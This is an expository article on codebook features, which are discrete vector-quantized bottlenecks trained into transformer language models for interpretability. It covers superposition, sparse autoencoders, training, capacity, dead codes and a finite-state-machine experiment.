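# Codebook features: discrete, interpretable variables trained into language models

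## Hidden states, features and vector quantization

Codebook features are a fixed vocabulary of learned vectors inside a language model. An ordinary model can pass any list of numbers between components, but a codebook model must build parts of that list by adding a few vectors from the vocabulary, each either included or left out. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman introduced the method in *Codebook Features* (2023) and tested it on models with up to 410 million parameters. They objected that ordinary networks mix many pieces of information in the same dense vector, and that nothing in it ever switches fully off.

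The method draws on interpretability research, the search for readable units inside networks, and on vector quantization, a compression technique that replaces a continuous vector with an entry from a list. Both are easier to understand with some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, a transformer looks up a starting vector for each token, called the embedding, and each layer then adjusts the vector at every position. The vector at a given layer and position is called the hidden state, or activation. It has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features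 in Language Models* (2023).

Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. For the current position, it computes a weight for every position so far, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. To continue "Mary and John sat down. Mary passed the salt to", the model needs attention heads to carry John's name to the end of the sentence. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are called neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

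Neither kind of component overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream:

final hidden state = embedding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

A final matrix converts this sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Because the matrix acts on a sum, every component makes its own direct contribution to the scores, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. For the same reason, one can constrain what a single head or MLP block adds without changing the rest of the stream.

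Training lowers the loss, which is the average prediction error over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token | preceding tokens)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If that probability were always one tenth, the loss would be about 2.30. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.1 in the loss means that the typical probability of the right token has dropped by roughly 10%. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

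### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this is a month". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

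*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops one explanation. It treats features as directions in the space of hidden states, so two features with strengths x₁ and x₂ appear together as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates a little overlap can use these directions to store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

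In the smallest case, a network stores two features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If the first feature has strength 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8 and the two readings are 0.8 and 0, both correct. The scheme fails only when both features are present. If both have strength 1, for example, h is 0 and so are both readings. But if each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in only one out of ten thousand, so the network can store the second feature with very few errors.

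Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learned such arrangements, using five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the remaining two. This crosstalk is called interference. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset before the ReLU can suppress the 0.31 readings as well.

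According to the theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition requires that features be sparse and that the network tolerate some interference. Rare features are then the natural candidates for sharing space, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. All of this comes from tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. For language models, superposition is a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers should look for directions rather than inspect neurons one by one.

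### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding those directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's hidden states as sparse weighted sums of learned directions. Researchers run a trained language model over a large body of text, record its hidden states at one place, and train the autoencoder on the recordings without changing the language model. Bricken and colleagues, for example, recorded 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron MLP layer and used them to train autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features.

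For a hidden state x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − m) + b)

x̂ = m + Df

Here E and D are learned matrices and m and b are learned offsets. The vector f has one entry per feature, usually far more entries than x has, and the columns of D are the feature directions. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from x. The second penalizes the total activation, which drives most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making f small and the directions in D long to compensate, so Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of the directions.

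The penalty also pulls every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They keep the k largest entries of E(x − m), set the others to zero, and train on reconstruction alone, so k fixes the sparsity directly. A codebook also picks a top k, but its codes are either on or off, while an SAE feature can be weakly or strongly active.

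The reconstruction error is the part of the hidden state that x̂ fails to reproduce, and it can be sizeable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, leaving up to about a third unexplained. Large dictionaries can also contain many dead features. Roughly two thirds of the 34 million features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

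### Vector quantization and the straight-through estimator

Vector quantization is much older than codebook features. It replaces each vector with the most similar entry in a codebook, which is a list of C vectors. Suppose the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The vector (0.9, 0.3) is closest to (1, 0), so (1, 0) replaces it and the difference between them is lost. In return, one only has to store the index of the chosen entry for each vector, which takes 9 bits with 512 entries.

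van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, put this step in the middle of a neural network and called the result VQ-VAE (vector quantised-variational autoencoder). An encoder turns an image or a sound clip into a grid of vectors, the nearest codebook entry replaces each of them, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the replacements. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels became a 32 by 32 grid of choices among 512 entries, about 43 times fewer bits, and the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. On a benchmark of small images the model scored 4.67 bits per dimension against 4.51 for a comparable model with continuous variables (lower is better), so going discrete had a modest cost.

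The speech result is more interesting for interpretability. The researchers trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes on raw audio, without labels, and then matched each code to the phoneme it most often accompanied. With 41 possible phonemes, the matched phoneme was correct 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. So a network trained only to compress sound had learned codes that partly corresponded to phonemes. The researchers suggest that one reason for the errors is that a code's meaning may depend on the codes before it.

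The lookup is hard to train through because its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A tiny shift in the encoder's output almost always leaves the nearest entry the same, so nothing downstream changes. Where the nearest entry does change, the output jumps. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) compared remedies for the same problem in neurons that either fire or don't. With one of these, the straight-through estimator, the network makes its discrete choice on the forward pass, and the training procedure copies the gradient straight across that choice on the backward pass, as if it had not happened.

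In the small example above, suppose the loss would fall if the decoder's input (1, 0) moved upwards. The estimator applies the same gradient to the encoder's output, which moves (0.9, 0.3) upwards. After enough of these updates, (0, 1) becomes the nearest entry and is chosen instead. This is not the encoder's true gradient, and *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the estimator as biased but effective.

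Copying the gradient past the lookup leaves the codebook entries with no training signal from the reconstruction, so VQ-VAE adds two terms to its loss:

L = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here z is the encoder's output, e is the chosen entry, and sg ("stop-gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The middle term moves the entry towards the vectors it replaces, much as k-means clustering moves each centre to the average of its cluster. The last term keeps the encoder's output near the entry. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values between 0.1 and 2.0 gave similar results.

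VQ-VAE quantizes at one point in the network and uses one codebook entry per grid position. The codebook features method applies the same operation in the layers of a language model and can sum several entries.

### Built-in features and post-hoc extraction

An SAE and a codebook both give a list of learned vectors, with a few active at each position. The codebook is part of the language model, so removing it gives the later layers inputs unlike those they had in training. An SAE only describes the model, which runs the same after the SAE is removed.

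*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), classes a method as intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the model's critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Features of this kind are called *built-in*, while finding features in a model whose weights are already fixed is called *post-hoc extraction*.

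The distinction between post-hoc and intrinsic features is not sharp, since an experimenter can also change what a model writes by adding an SAE's direction to a hidden state. But in normal running the model computes with the original hidden state, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A codebook leaves no such remainder because the component passes on only the codes. Other components may still pass on continuous vectors, however, so information can bypass a codebook. The survey discusses a similar compromise in designs with side channels, which it counts as intrinsic but with some loss of fidelity.

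A built-in feature is trained together with the model, so the other weights could adapt to it. One can also fit a codebook to a finished model and pass the model's computation through it, but in that case the model's weights were not trained with the codebook.

### What a discrete semantic variable would require

To call a code a discrete semantic variable is to claim three separate things about it.

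The variable must have few possible values, because a continuous number can have different meanings at different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the single dimension of the residual stream that best represented apostrophes carried different information at different levels of activation. A code meets this requirement by construction because it is either on or off, but an SAE feature doesn't because its activation is graded.

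A code must also mean the same thing across inputs, which the codebook's construction does not guarantee. Bricken and colleagues tried training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they use a toy case with one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the ambiguous neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architecture alone cannot make a language model fully monosemantic,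 which directly challenges the codebook approach. The toy case depends on having fewer units than useful features. A large codebook should reduce this problem, though language may well have more features than any codebook has entries.

To check what a code means, we need to test both whether the concept is present whenever the code is active and whether the code is active whenever the concept is present. It is easy to test only one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave a high score to the explanation that the feature activates on "stop", which is far too broad.

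Finally, the variable must have a causal effect on the output, and that effect must agree with its label. A code could track months perfectly even if the later layers don't use it. Reading example texts wouldn't reveal this, so one has to intervene on the code. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that activated on apostrophes, the main change was a lower score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect from a working apostrophe detector. If a code activates on the names of months but switching it on makes the model write about the weather, the code has a causal effect but its label is probably wrong.

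## How a codebook is built into a transformer and trained

A codebook layer replaces the output vector of an attention head or MLP block with a sum of k learned vectors. The layer is simple, and most of the decisions Tamkin and colleagues had to make were about where to put these layers and how to train a network that contains hundreds of them.

### The layer step by step

Let a be the incoming vector, with N entries, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the C codes, each also with N entries. The layer first applies layer norm, a standard operation that subtracts the mean of a's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Tamkin and colleagues found that this improved accuracy and made training more stable. The layer then computes the cosine similarity between a and every code:

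sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Finally, the layer adds up the k codes with the highest similarity, giving each the same weight.

Suppose a = (3, 1) and the codebook contains the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). This example leaves out layer norm, which in two dimensions would turn almost every vector into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The cosine similarities between a and the codes are 0.95, 0.32, −0.95 and 0.82. With k = 1, the layer outputs the most similar code, (1, 0). With k = 2, it outputs the sum of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which is (1.6, 0.8). Multiplying a by ten doesn't change the similarities, so the output stays the same.

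With k = 3 the layer would also add (0, 1) and output (1.6, 1.8). This sum matches the direction of a less well than the sum of two codes did (a similarity of 0.87, against 0.99), because the layer ranks the codes one at a time without measuring how well their sum matches a. It also has to use exactly k codes at every position, even where fewer would do, and two nearly identical codes can both end up in the sum. Speech compression often uses a more careful scheme called residual quantization, which the review *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. A first quantizer picks a code, a second quantizes what the first left over, and so on. Tamkin and colleagues kept the simpler rule, though they suggest that letting k vary with the input might help.

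The layer also discards the length of a. An attention head in an ordinary model can write the same direction strongly or weakly, but a codebook model can express such differences only by choosing different codes. Tamkin and colleagues share the worry that this suits graded properties such as sentiment badly. They suggest that the network could use separate codes for separate levels, or activate several related codes at the same or neighbouring positions. The advantage is that a codebook has no small activations, since an inactive code contributes exactly zero. With neurons, and with sparse autoencoders trained on a sparsity penalty, important information might be spread across many small activations that a researcher would dismiss as noise.

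### Where the codebooks go

Every attention head has its own codebook. In the 410-million-parameter model, each layer has 16 heads, and each head computes 64 numbers per position. A projection matrix then turns these numbers into a vector of 1,024 entries, which the model adds to the residual stream. The codebook sits just before the projection, so its codes have 64 entries. Because the projection is linear, each active code still adds a fixed vector of 1,024 entries to the stream.

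An MLP block gets a single codebook, placed after the block and before its output is added to the residual stream, so its codes have 1,024 entries. In both cases, Tamkin and colleagues left the stream itself unchanged because deep networks are hard to optimize without an intact residual stream.

Codebooks can go on the attention heads, the MLP blocks or both, and the choice affects how much of the model becomes discrete. With codebooks on both, everything added to the residual stream after the embedding comes from a codebook. The embedding is a lookup by token, so the stream at any position is a sum of entries from fixed lists. Only the computations inside the components, such as the attention weights and MLP neurons, remain continuous.

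When only the attention heads have codebooks, the outputs of the MLP blocks remain dense. A feature that an MLP block computes can then travel up the residual stream without appearing in any code, and a researcher who reads only the codes will miss it. Information about earlier tokens, however, must pass through a head's codebook to reach the current one, because heads are the only route between positions. When only the MLP blocks have codebooks, information moves between positions in dense form.

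Some of the smaller models have codebooks after each attention head and after the MLP blocks, the arrangement described in the researchers' blog post for the Stanford AI Lab. The 410-million-parameter results come from models with codebooks on only one kind of component. The model whose codes the researchers interpreted and steered had codebooks on the attention heads, so its MLP outputs were dense in all 24 layers. The released software can also place a codebook on the output of a whole transformer layer, according to the project description on the software index Ecosyste.ms. That placement would quantize the residual stream itself and leave no dense path around the codebook.

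### The loss and the gradients

Tamkin and colleagues start from a model that someone has already trained, insert the codebooks and then train the codes and the model's weights together. This is cheaper than starting from nothing. The loss has two parts:

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(x), sg[x])

L_LM is the usual next-token loss. In the second part, x is the vector that enters a codebook, C(x) is the sum that comes out, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. sg is the stop-gradient from VQ-VAE, which treats x as a constant during training. In the paper, λ is 1.

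The second part is necessary because cosine similarity does not depend on a code's length. If the code (1, 0) in the example grew to (50, 0), the layer would select it as often as before, but its output would be fifty times longer. Tamkin and colleagues found that codes tended to grow during training, which caused instability. The squared difference penalizes outputs whose size differs from the input's. For a = (3, 1), it is (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5 when the output is (1, 0) and 1,105 when the output is (50, 0).

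Without the stop-gradient, training could also reduce this difference by making the heads and MLP blocks produce vectors that are easy to quantize. Such vectors may not be useful for predicting text, and Tamkin and colleagues found the stop-gradient important for preserving the model's capabilities. VQ-VAE, by contrast, trains its encoder to produce vectors close to the codebook.

Because the layer outputs the plain sum of the active codes, each active code receives exactly the gradient that arrives at the output, and inactive codes receive none. In the example with k = 2, the output (1.6, 0.8) falls short of (3, 1) by (1.4, 0.2), so the second part of the loss pushes both active codes in the direction (1.4, 0.2). Only their sum has to match (3, 1), so the loss doesn't pull each code towards it individually. Two codes that were always active together would receive identical gradients throughout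 training, so codes can develop different meanings only because they are active at different positions.

The weights in front of the codebook need a gradient too, and this is the job of the straight-through estimator. Guo and colleagues give its usual form, in which the layer outputs

x + sg[c − x]

where c is the chosen code. This expression has the value c, but its gradient goes entirely to x. In this form the code gets no gradient at all from the prediction loss, whereas Tamkin and colleagues do send that gradient to the active codes. They do not state whether they send it to x as well.

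A head's output reaches the rest of the model only through its codebook, and the stop-gradient already blocks one path for the gradient to return. If the codebook passed no gradient to x, the weights that determine where the head attends and what information it takes from there would not train. Tamkin and colleagues cite the straight-through estimator and describe training 24-layer networks end to end, so the gradient probably does reach x.

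Training used the Adam optimizer, with a learning rate that usually peaked at 0.0005, and ran on one to four A100 GPUs. Each codebook had 10,000 codes by default. The 410-million-parameter model trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 24 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 490 million tokens in total. Neither initializing the codes from k-means clusters of the model's activations nor using weight decay helped.

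### How much information a codebook can pass on

A codebook with C codes, of which k are active, has as many possible outputs as there are ways to choose k things out of C when order does not matter. The number of bits it can transmit per position is therefore

log₂ (C choose k)

rounded up. With C = 10,000 and k = 1 there are 10,000 possibilities, which need 14 bits. With k = 8, eight choices in order would carry about 106.3 bits, but each set of eight codes has 8! = 40,320 orderings that all give the same sum. Dividing by 40,320 removes about 15.3 bits and leaves 91. With k = 100 the capacity is 804 bits.

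For comparison, a vector of 1,024 numbers takes up 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number, and 4,096 bits even at 4 bits per number. In their summary for FAR AI, a research organization, Tamkin and colleagues write that a codebook can shrink the information in an activation vector by a factor of more than 100, usually with less than a 5% loss in accuracy. Comparing the 91 bits of a single codebook with the 16,384 bits of the full vector gives a factor of 180. But each layer of the 410-million-parameter model has 16 heads with a codebook each, so its heads can transmit 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, which makes the reduction about elevenfold. The reduction is the same for a single head, whose 64 numbers take up 1,024 bits. For an MLP codebook with k = 100, the factor is about 20. The factor exceeds 100 in their small finite-state-machine model with k = 1, where 14 bits replace an MLP output of 128 numbers,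 or 2,048 bits.

An elevenfold reduction is still a tight bottleneck, but the figures for both the dense vector and the codebook are upper limits. A dense vector probably doesn't make good use of all 16 bits in each number, and a codebook carries less than its capacity if some codes occur far more often than others. In the attention-only model, each MLP block also still adds a full dense vector to the stream.

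Capacity also bears on whether one can read codes individually. The 91 bits count sets of eight codes, and the formula doesn't require each code to have its own meaning. Tamkin and colleagues raise the possibility that codes 1 and 2 together might stand for happiness while codes 1 and 3 together stand for cars. They reply that a rule as simple as cosine similarity makes it hard to select codes in such intricate combinations, and that the directions found by sparse autoencoders could have the same problem. Their argument is plausible, but it concerns only what the selection rule makes easy. The natural check would be to look for codes that regularly fire together, which they leave to future work.

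The MLP codebooks generally did worse than the attention codebooks, and raising k brought diminishing returns. Tamkin and colleagues addressed this with grouped codebooks, a version of a signal-processing technique called product quantization. They split the MLP output of 1,024 numbers into 16 chunks of 64, gave each chunk its own codebook and joined the 16 results. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, next-token accuracy rose from 42.5% with a single codebook and k = 100 to 48.5% with 16 codebooks and k = 64 each. The grouped version also needed a learning rate ten times higher for the codes than for the rest of the model, which raised accuracy by four to five percentage points and made training more stable.

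The improvement makes the layer less sparse. Sixteen codebooks with 64 active codes each make 1,024 active codes per layer and position, as many as the vector has entries. If each codebook has the default 10,000 codes, the capacity is 16 × 555 = 8,880 bits, more than half that of the vector at 16 bits per entry and about twice that at 4 bits. To interpret such a layer at one token, a researcher has to look up about a thousand codes, compared with 128 for a layer of attention codebooks with k = 8. So the grouped result shows that a discrete layer can be accurate, but it is weaker evidence that a layer can be both sparse and accurate.

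### What happens without each ingredient

Tamkin and colleagues took the attention-codebook versions of three models and removed parts of the training recipe. In one run they started from random weights instead of a trained model. In another they froze the model and trained only the codes on the original loss. In a third they froze the model and trained the codes only to reconstruct its activations, which is close to running a VQ-VAE at every layer. The figures for TinyStories (a set of simple children's stories) and WikiText-103 are next-token accuracies. The figure for the finite-state machine is the share of generated transitions that the machine allows.

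| Model | Full method | Random start | Frozen model | Frozen model, reconstruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 layer | 57.91% | 55.67% | 47.08% | 51.73% |
| Finite-state machine, 4 layers | 96.39% | 52.35% | 58.48% | 43.44% |
| WikiText-103, 24 layers | 46.16% | 38.53% | 31.22% | 28.35% |

Freezing the model reduces accuracy the most consistently. Accuracy falls by 11 percentage points on TinyStories, 15 on WikiText-103 and 38 on the finite-state machine, even though the codes train on the same loss as before. Much of the full method's accuracy therefore comes from the rest of the network adjusting to the codebooks. As Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, this means the codes describe a new network rather than the original one. Codes from a finetuned Pythia-410M, for example, give only indirect evidence of how the original model works.

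The depth of the model may also matter. When trained on reconstruction alone, the one-layer model loses about 6 points and the 24-layer model loses about 18. We would expect this if each codebook introduced a small error and later layers, not trained to handle such errors, passed them on and added their own. But the two models also differ in size and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

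The effect of starting from random weights is harder to interpret. The randomly initialized model does almost 8 points worse on WikiText-103, but it also had none of Pythia's pretraining and learned only from the 490 million tokens of the finetuning run. An ordinary model would also do worse under those conditions, and the ablation does not include one trained that way. The finite-state machine gives clearer evidence because the task requires no outside knowledge. The ordinary model makes valid transitions 96.77% of the time, whereas the codebook model that started from random weights does so 52% of the time. It seems much easier to learn this task with continuous vectors and then make the solution discrete than to learn it with codebooks from the start. The gap is only about 2 points on TinyStories, so the difficulty is not universal.

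On TinyStories, frozen-model codes trained only on reconstruction did almost 5 points better than codes trained to predict the next token. This seems odd, because codes trained directly for prediction should be at least as good at it if training finds good values for them, but it may not have done so here. Tamkin and colleagues note that they did not tune the hyperparameters exhaustively for each ablation, so differences of a few points probably don't mean much.

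### Size and speed

The codebooks add about 246 million parameters to a model of 410 million, since each of the 16 heads in each of the 24 layers has 10,000 codes of 64 numbers. The weights file of the released model, taufeeque's *pythia410m_wikitext_attn_codebook_model* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is 2.71 GB, close to the 2.6 GB that the combined 656 million parameters would need as 32-bit numbers.

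The layer compares its input with all 10,000 codes to find the most similar ones, which adds 246 million multiplications per token across the whole model. The final sum takes little computation by comparison because it involves only k codes. Tamkin and colleagues measured the slowdown on an A100 GPU with batches of 64. The 410-million-parameter model dropped from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens per second (69%), and a 70-million-parameter model dropped from 57.5 to 27.9 (51%).

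Part of this slowdown is avoidable. Dividing by the length of a does not change the ranking of the codes, so once each code has unit length, the layer only needs to find the codes with the largest inner product with a. Fast algorithms exist for this search. With one from the FAISS library, the larger model reached 7.2 tokens per second, 51% below its original speed, and the smaller one reached 37.4, 35% below its original speed. Tamkin and colleagues expected further optimization to narrow the gap. At these sizes the slowdown is tolerable for research, but a company that serves a model to many users would be unlikely to accept half the speed without a clear benefit.

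### Dead codes

The search is even more wasteful because many codes are never selected. Tamkin and colleagues counted the codes that activated at least once across 10,240 test sequences of 128 tokens in the finite-state-machine model with k = 1 and codebooks on both heads and MLP blocks. The model had 20 codebooks of 10,000 codes each, and the number of active codes per codebook ranged from 11 to 3,071. In total, about 13,900 of the 200,000 codes were active, or 7%.

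The training rule makes this likely because only active codes receive a gradient. The reconstruction term moves them closer to the vectors they replace, which makes them more likely to be selected again. A code that starts far from all the activations stays where it is. In the earlier example, if every activation pointed to the right, (−1, 0) would never be among the most similar codes, so training would never move it.

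Some of the unused codes are harmless, however. The codebook with 11 active codes belongs to the first MLP block. In this architecture, the heads and the MLP block of a layer work in parallel, so the first MLP block receives only the embedding of the current token. Since the text consists of ten digits, the block cannot need many more than 11 codes. More surprisingly, Tamkin and colleagues got worse accuracy when they started with fewer codes than when they started with too many. They infer that dead codes play some role in optimization. A large random codebook may give each activation a better chance of starting near a suitable code, after which the codes left unused are no longer needed.

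Even among codes that are not dead, usage is very uneven. In a one-layer TinyStories model, a few codes activated extremely often and many hardly ever did, a pattern that reminded Tamkin and colleagues of word frequencies in natural language. Rare codes are not necessarily a flaw, since many concepts are rare, but they are harder to interpret because there are fewer examples to look at.

### Later remedies, mostly from audio

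Since 2023, most of the relevant engineering has come from people who build audio models, which turn sound into discrete tokens for a language model to process. They call the problem codebook collapse, and Guo and colleagues describe it as a known weakness of vector quantization in high-dimensional spaces. Their review lists several remedies: replacing codes that have been idle for a long time, penalizing uneven usage, doing the lookup in fewer dimensions, or passing all codes through a shared linear map so that every update moves all of them.

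The first remedy is to replace codes that are rarely used. *Vector Quantization*, a PyTorch library on PyPI, includes a version from the audio codec SoundStream. When a code's usage falls below a threshold, the library replaces it with a random vector from the current batch. Because the new code matches actual data, it has a good chance of becoming active. The library also offers cosine similarity to improve code usage. This is evidently not enough by itself, since Tamkin and colleagues used it and still ended up with mostly dead codes in their finite-state-machine model.

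Finite scalar quantization avoids the problem by having no learned codes. It rounds each entry of the vector separately to one of L levels. For odd L, the formula that Guo and colleagues give is

q(xᵢ) = round(⌊L/2⌋ · tanh(xᵢ))

With L = 5, an entry of 0.9 becomes round(2 × 0.716) = 1, and the possible values run from −2 to 2. A vector with six entries then has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible outcomes. These outcomes are fixed rather than learned, so none can fall out of use for lack of training. Guo and colleagues write that the method reportedly uses more of its possible outcomes than vector quantization does, especially when there are very many of them. But it loses properties that are valuable for interpretability, because each entry has five ordered levels instead of being on or off, and there is no separate vector for each concept that a researcher could label and switch on.

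The sudden insertion of a codebook into a trained network causes a different problem. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a setting rather like that of Tamkin and colleagues: a trained 24-layer audio encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, into which the team inserted a codebook of 32,768 codes that uses cosine similarity. They found that inserting it abruptly was unstable, so they blended it in with

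h_out = h + α(h_q − h)

where h is the continuous vector, h_q is its quantized version, and α rises from 0 to 1 during an initial phase of training. If h is (3, 1) and h_q is (1, 0), the output at α = 0.25 is (2.5, 0.75), still close to the original. At α = 1 it is (1, 0), and the layer has become an ordinary codebook.

The Qwen Team also unfroze the network in stages. They first froze the layers before the codebook and trained only the codebook and the layers after it. This gave the codebook a stable set of vectors to fit while the later layers adapted to its output. They then trained the whole network. More than 99% of the codes remained in use, which the team attributes to dedicated mechanisms in the quantizer that they don't describe.

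Tamkin and colleagues describe neither blending nor staged unfreezing, and relied on layer norm and the reconstruction term for stability. Both techniques would be easy to try in a codebook language model and might recover some of the lost accuracy. But the audio results may not carry over, because the Qwen encoder has a single codebook with one active code, whereas the 410-million-parameter language model has 384 codebooks with eight active codes each. The goals also differ. An audio codebook is meant to preserve the words and the melody at a low bitrate, so an unused code is wasted space. For interpretability, a codebook that spreads one concept over twenty codes so that all of them are used could be worse than one with twenty clear codes and thousands of unused ones.

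## Codes for the states of a finite-state machine

Nobody has a complete list of the features a model needs for ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether a codebook has found the right ones. Tamkin and colleagues therefore began with TokFSM, an artificial dataset for which they knew these features in advance.

### The TokFSM task

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. This one has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten randomly chosen successors, and the machine moves to each of them with probability 0.1. The model receives each digit as a separate token, so the states 18, 00 and 39 become 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. A full sequence has 128 tokens.

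Splitting the states into digits makes the task a little like language, where a word can span several tokens. One digit does not identify a state, so the attention heads have to combine two digits. The model also has to track which digits form a state, since 04-89 and 48-90 both contain the digits 4, 8, 9 in a row but consist of different states.

After state 40, the model has to predict the first digit of the next state, which depends on the current state. If that digit is 5, the model then has to predict the second digit, which depends on both the 40 and the 5. A state's ten successors start with about seven different digits on average, so there are 686 possible combinations of a state and a following digit. The model therefore has to distinguish 786 situations, made up of the 100 states and these 686 combinations.

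Even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which of the ten successors comes next, so its loss is at least ln 10 per transition, or about 1.151 per token. Its accuracy can average at most about 47%. Guessing the most common first digit is right about a quarter of the time, and the best guess for the second digit is right about 69% of the time, because often only one successor starts with the digit just seen. An ordinary transformer with four layers, four attention heads per layer and hidden states of 128 numbers comes close to both limits, with a loss of 1.179 and an accuracy of 46.36%.

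A more useful measure is the share of valid transitions in sequences the model generates. Random digits would produce a valid transition 10% of the time, while the ordinary model does so 96.77% of the time.

### State codes and state-plus-digit codes

Tamkin and colleagues analysed a model with codebooks on every attention head and MLP block. The model used k = 1, so each codebook outputs one code per position. They looked at where each code was active and tried to find a pattern.

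The MLP codes in layer 0, the first of four layers, respond to single digits. In the MLP codebooks of layers 1 to 3, Tamkin and colleagues found *state codes*, which activate on the second digit of a particular state, and *state-plus-digit codes*, which activate on a particular digit when it follows a particular state. Code 2543 in layer 2 is a state code for 40. In 50-40-59, it activates on the 0 of 40 but not on the 0 of 50. It also doesn't activate in 74-05, where the adjacent 4 and 0 belong to different states.

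Some codes do not correspond to a single state. Code 2527 in MLP layer 1 activates on the 9 in both 04-89 and 48-90, so it does not distinguish two situations that the model has to separate. Some attention codes respond to all states that start with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53. These states have nothing else in common, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that such codes may be an intermediate step towards identifying the state, or a leftover. They could find no pattern in other codes.

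The researchers measured how precisely each state code detected its state. If a code activates 1,000 times and the machine is in state 40 for 971 of them, the code's precision for state 40 is 97.1%. A neuron has no natural boundary between on and off, so they set each neuron's threshold to detect the same share of a state's occurrences as the code did, then chose the neuron with the highest precision. Average precision was 97.1% for the codes and 70.5% for the best neurons.

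This is a clear advantage, although the average covers only codes that Tamkin and colleagues had already identified as state codes. They write in their blog post that the model gives almost every state a separate code, but they note in the paper's appendix that in many cases several states, or several combinations of state and digit, activate the same code.

### Why states come to share codes

The number of active codes rises and then falls again through the layers:

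| Layer | Active codes per attention head | Active codes in the MLP codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40–49 | 11 |
| 1 | 293–657 | 1,027 |
| 2 | 1,103–3,071 | 943 |
| 3 | 282–1,233 | 247 |

The MLP codebooks in layers 1 and 2 have enough active codes for each of the 786 situations to have its own. The last MLP codebook has only 247 active codes, so some situations have to share a code.

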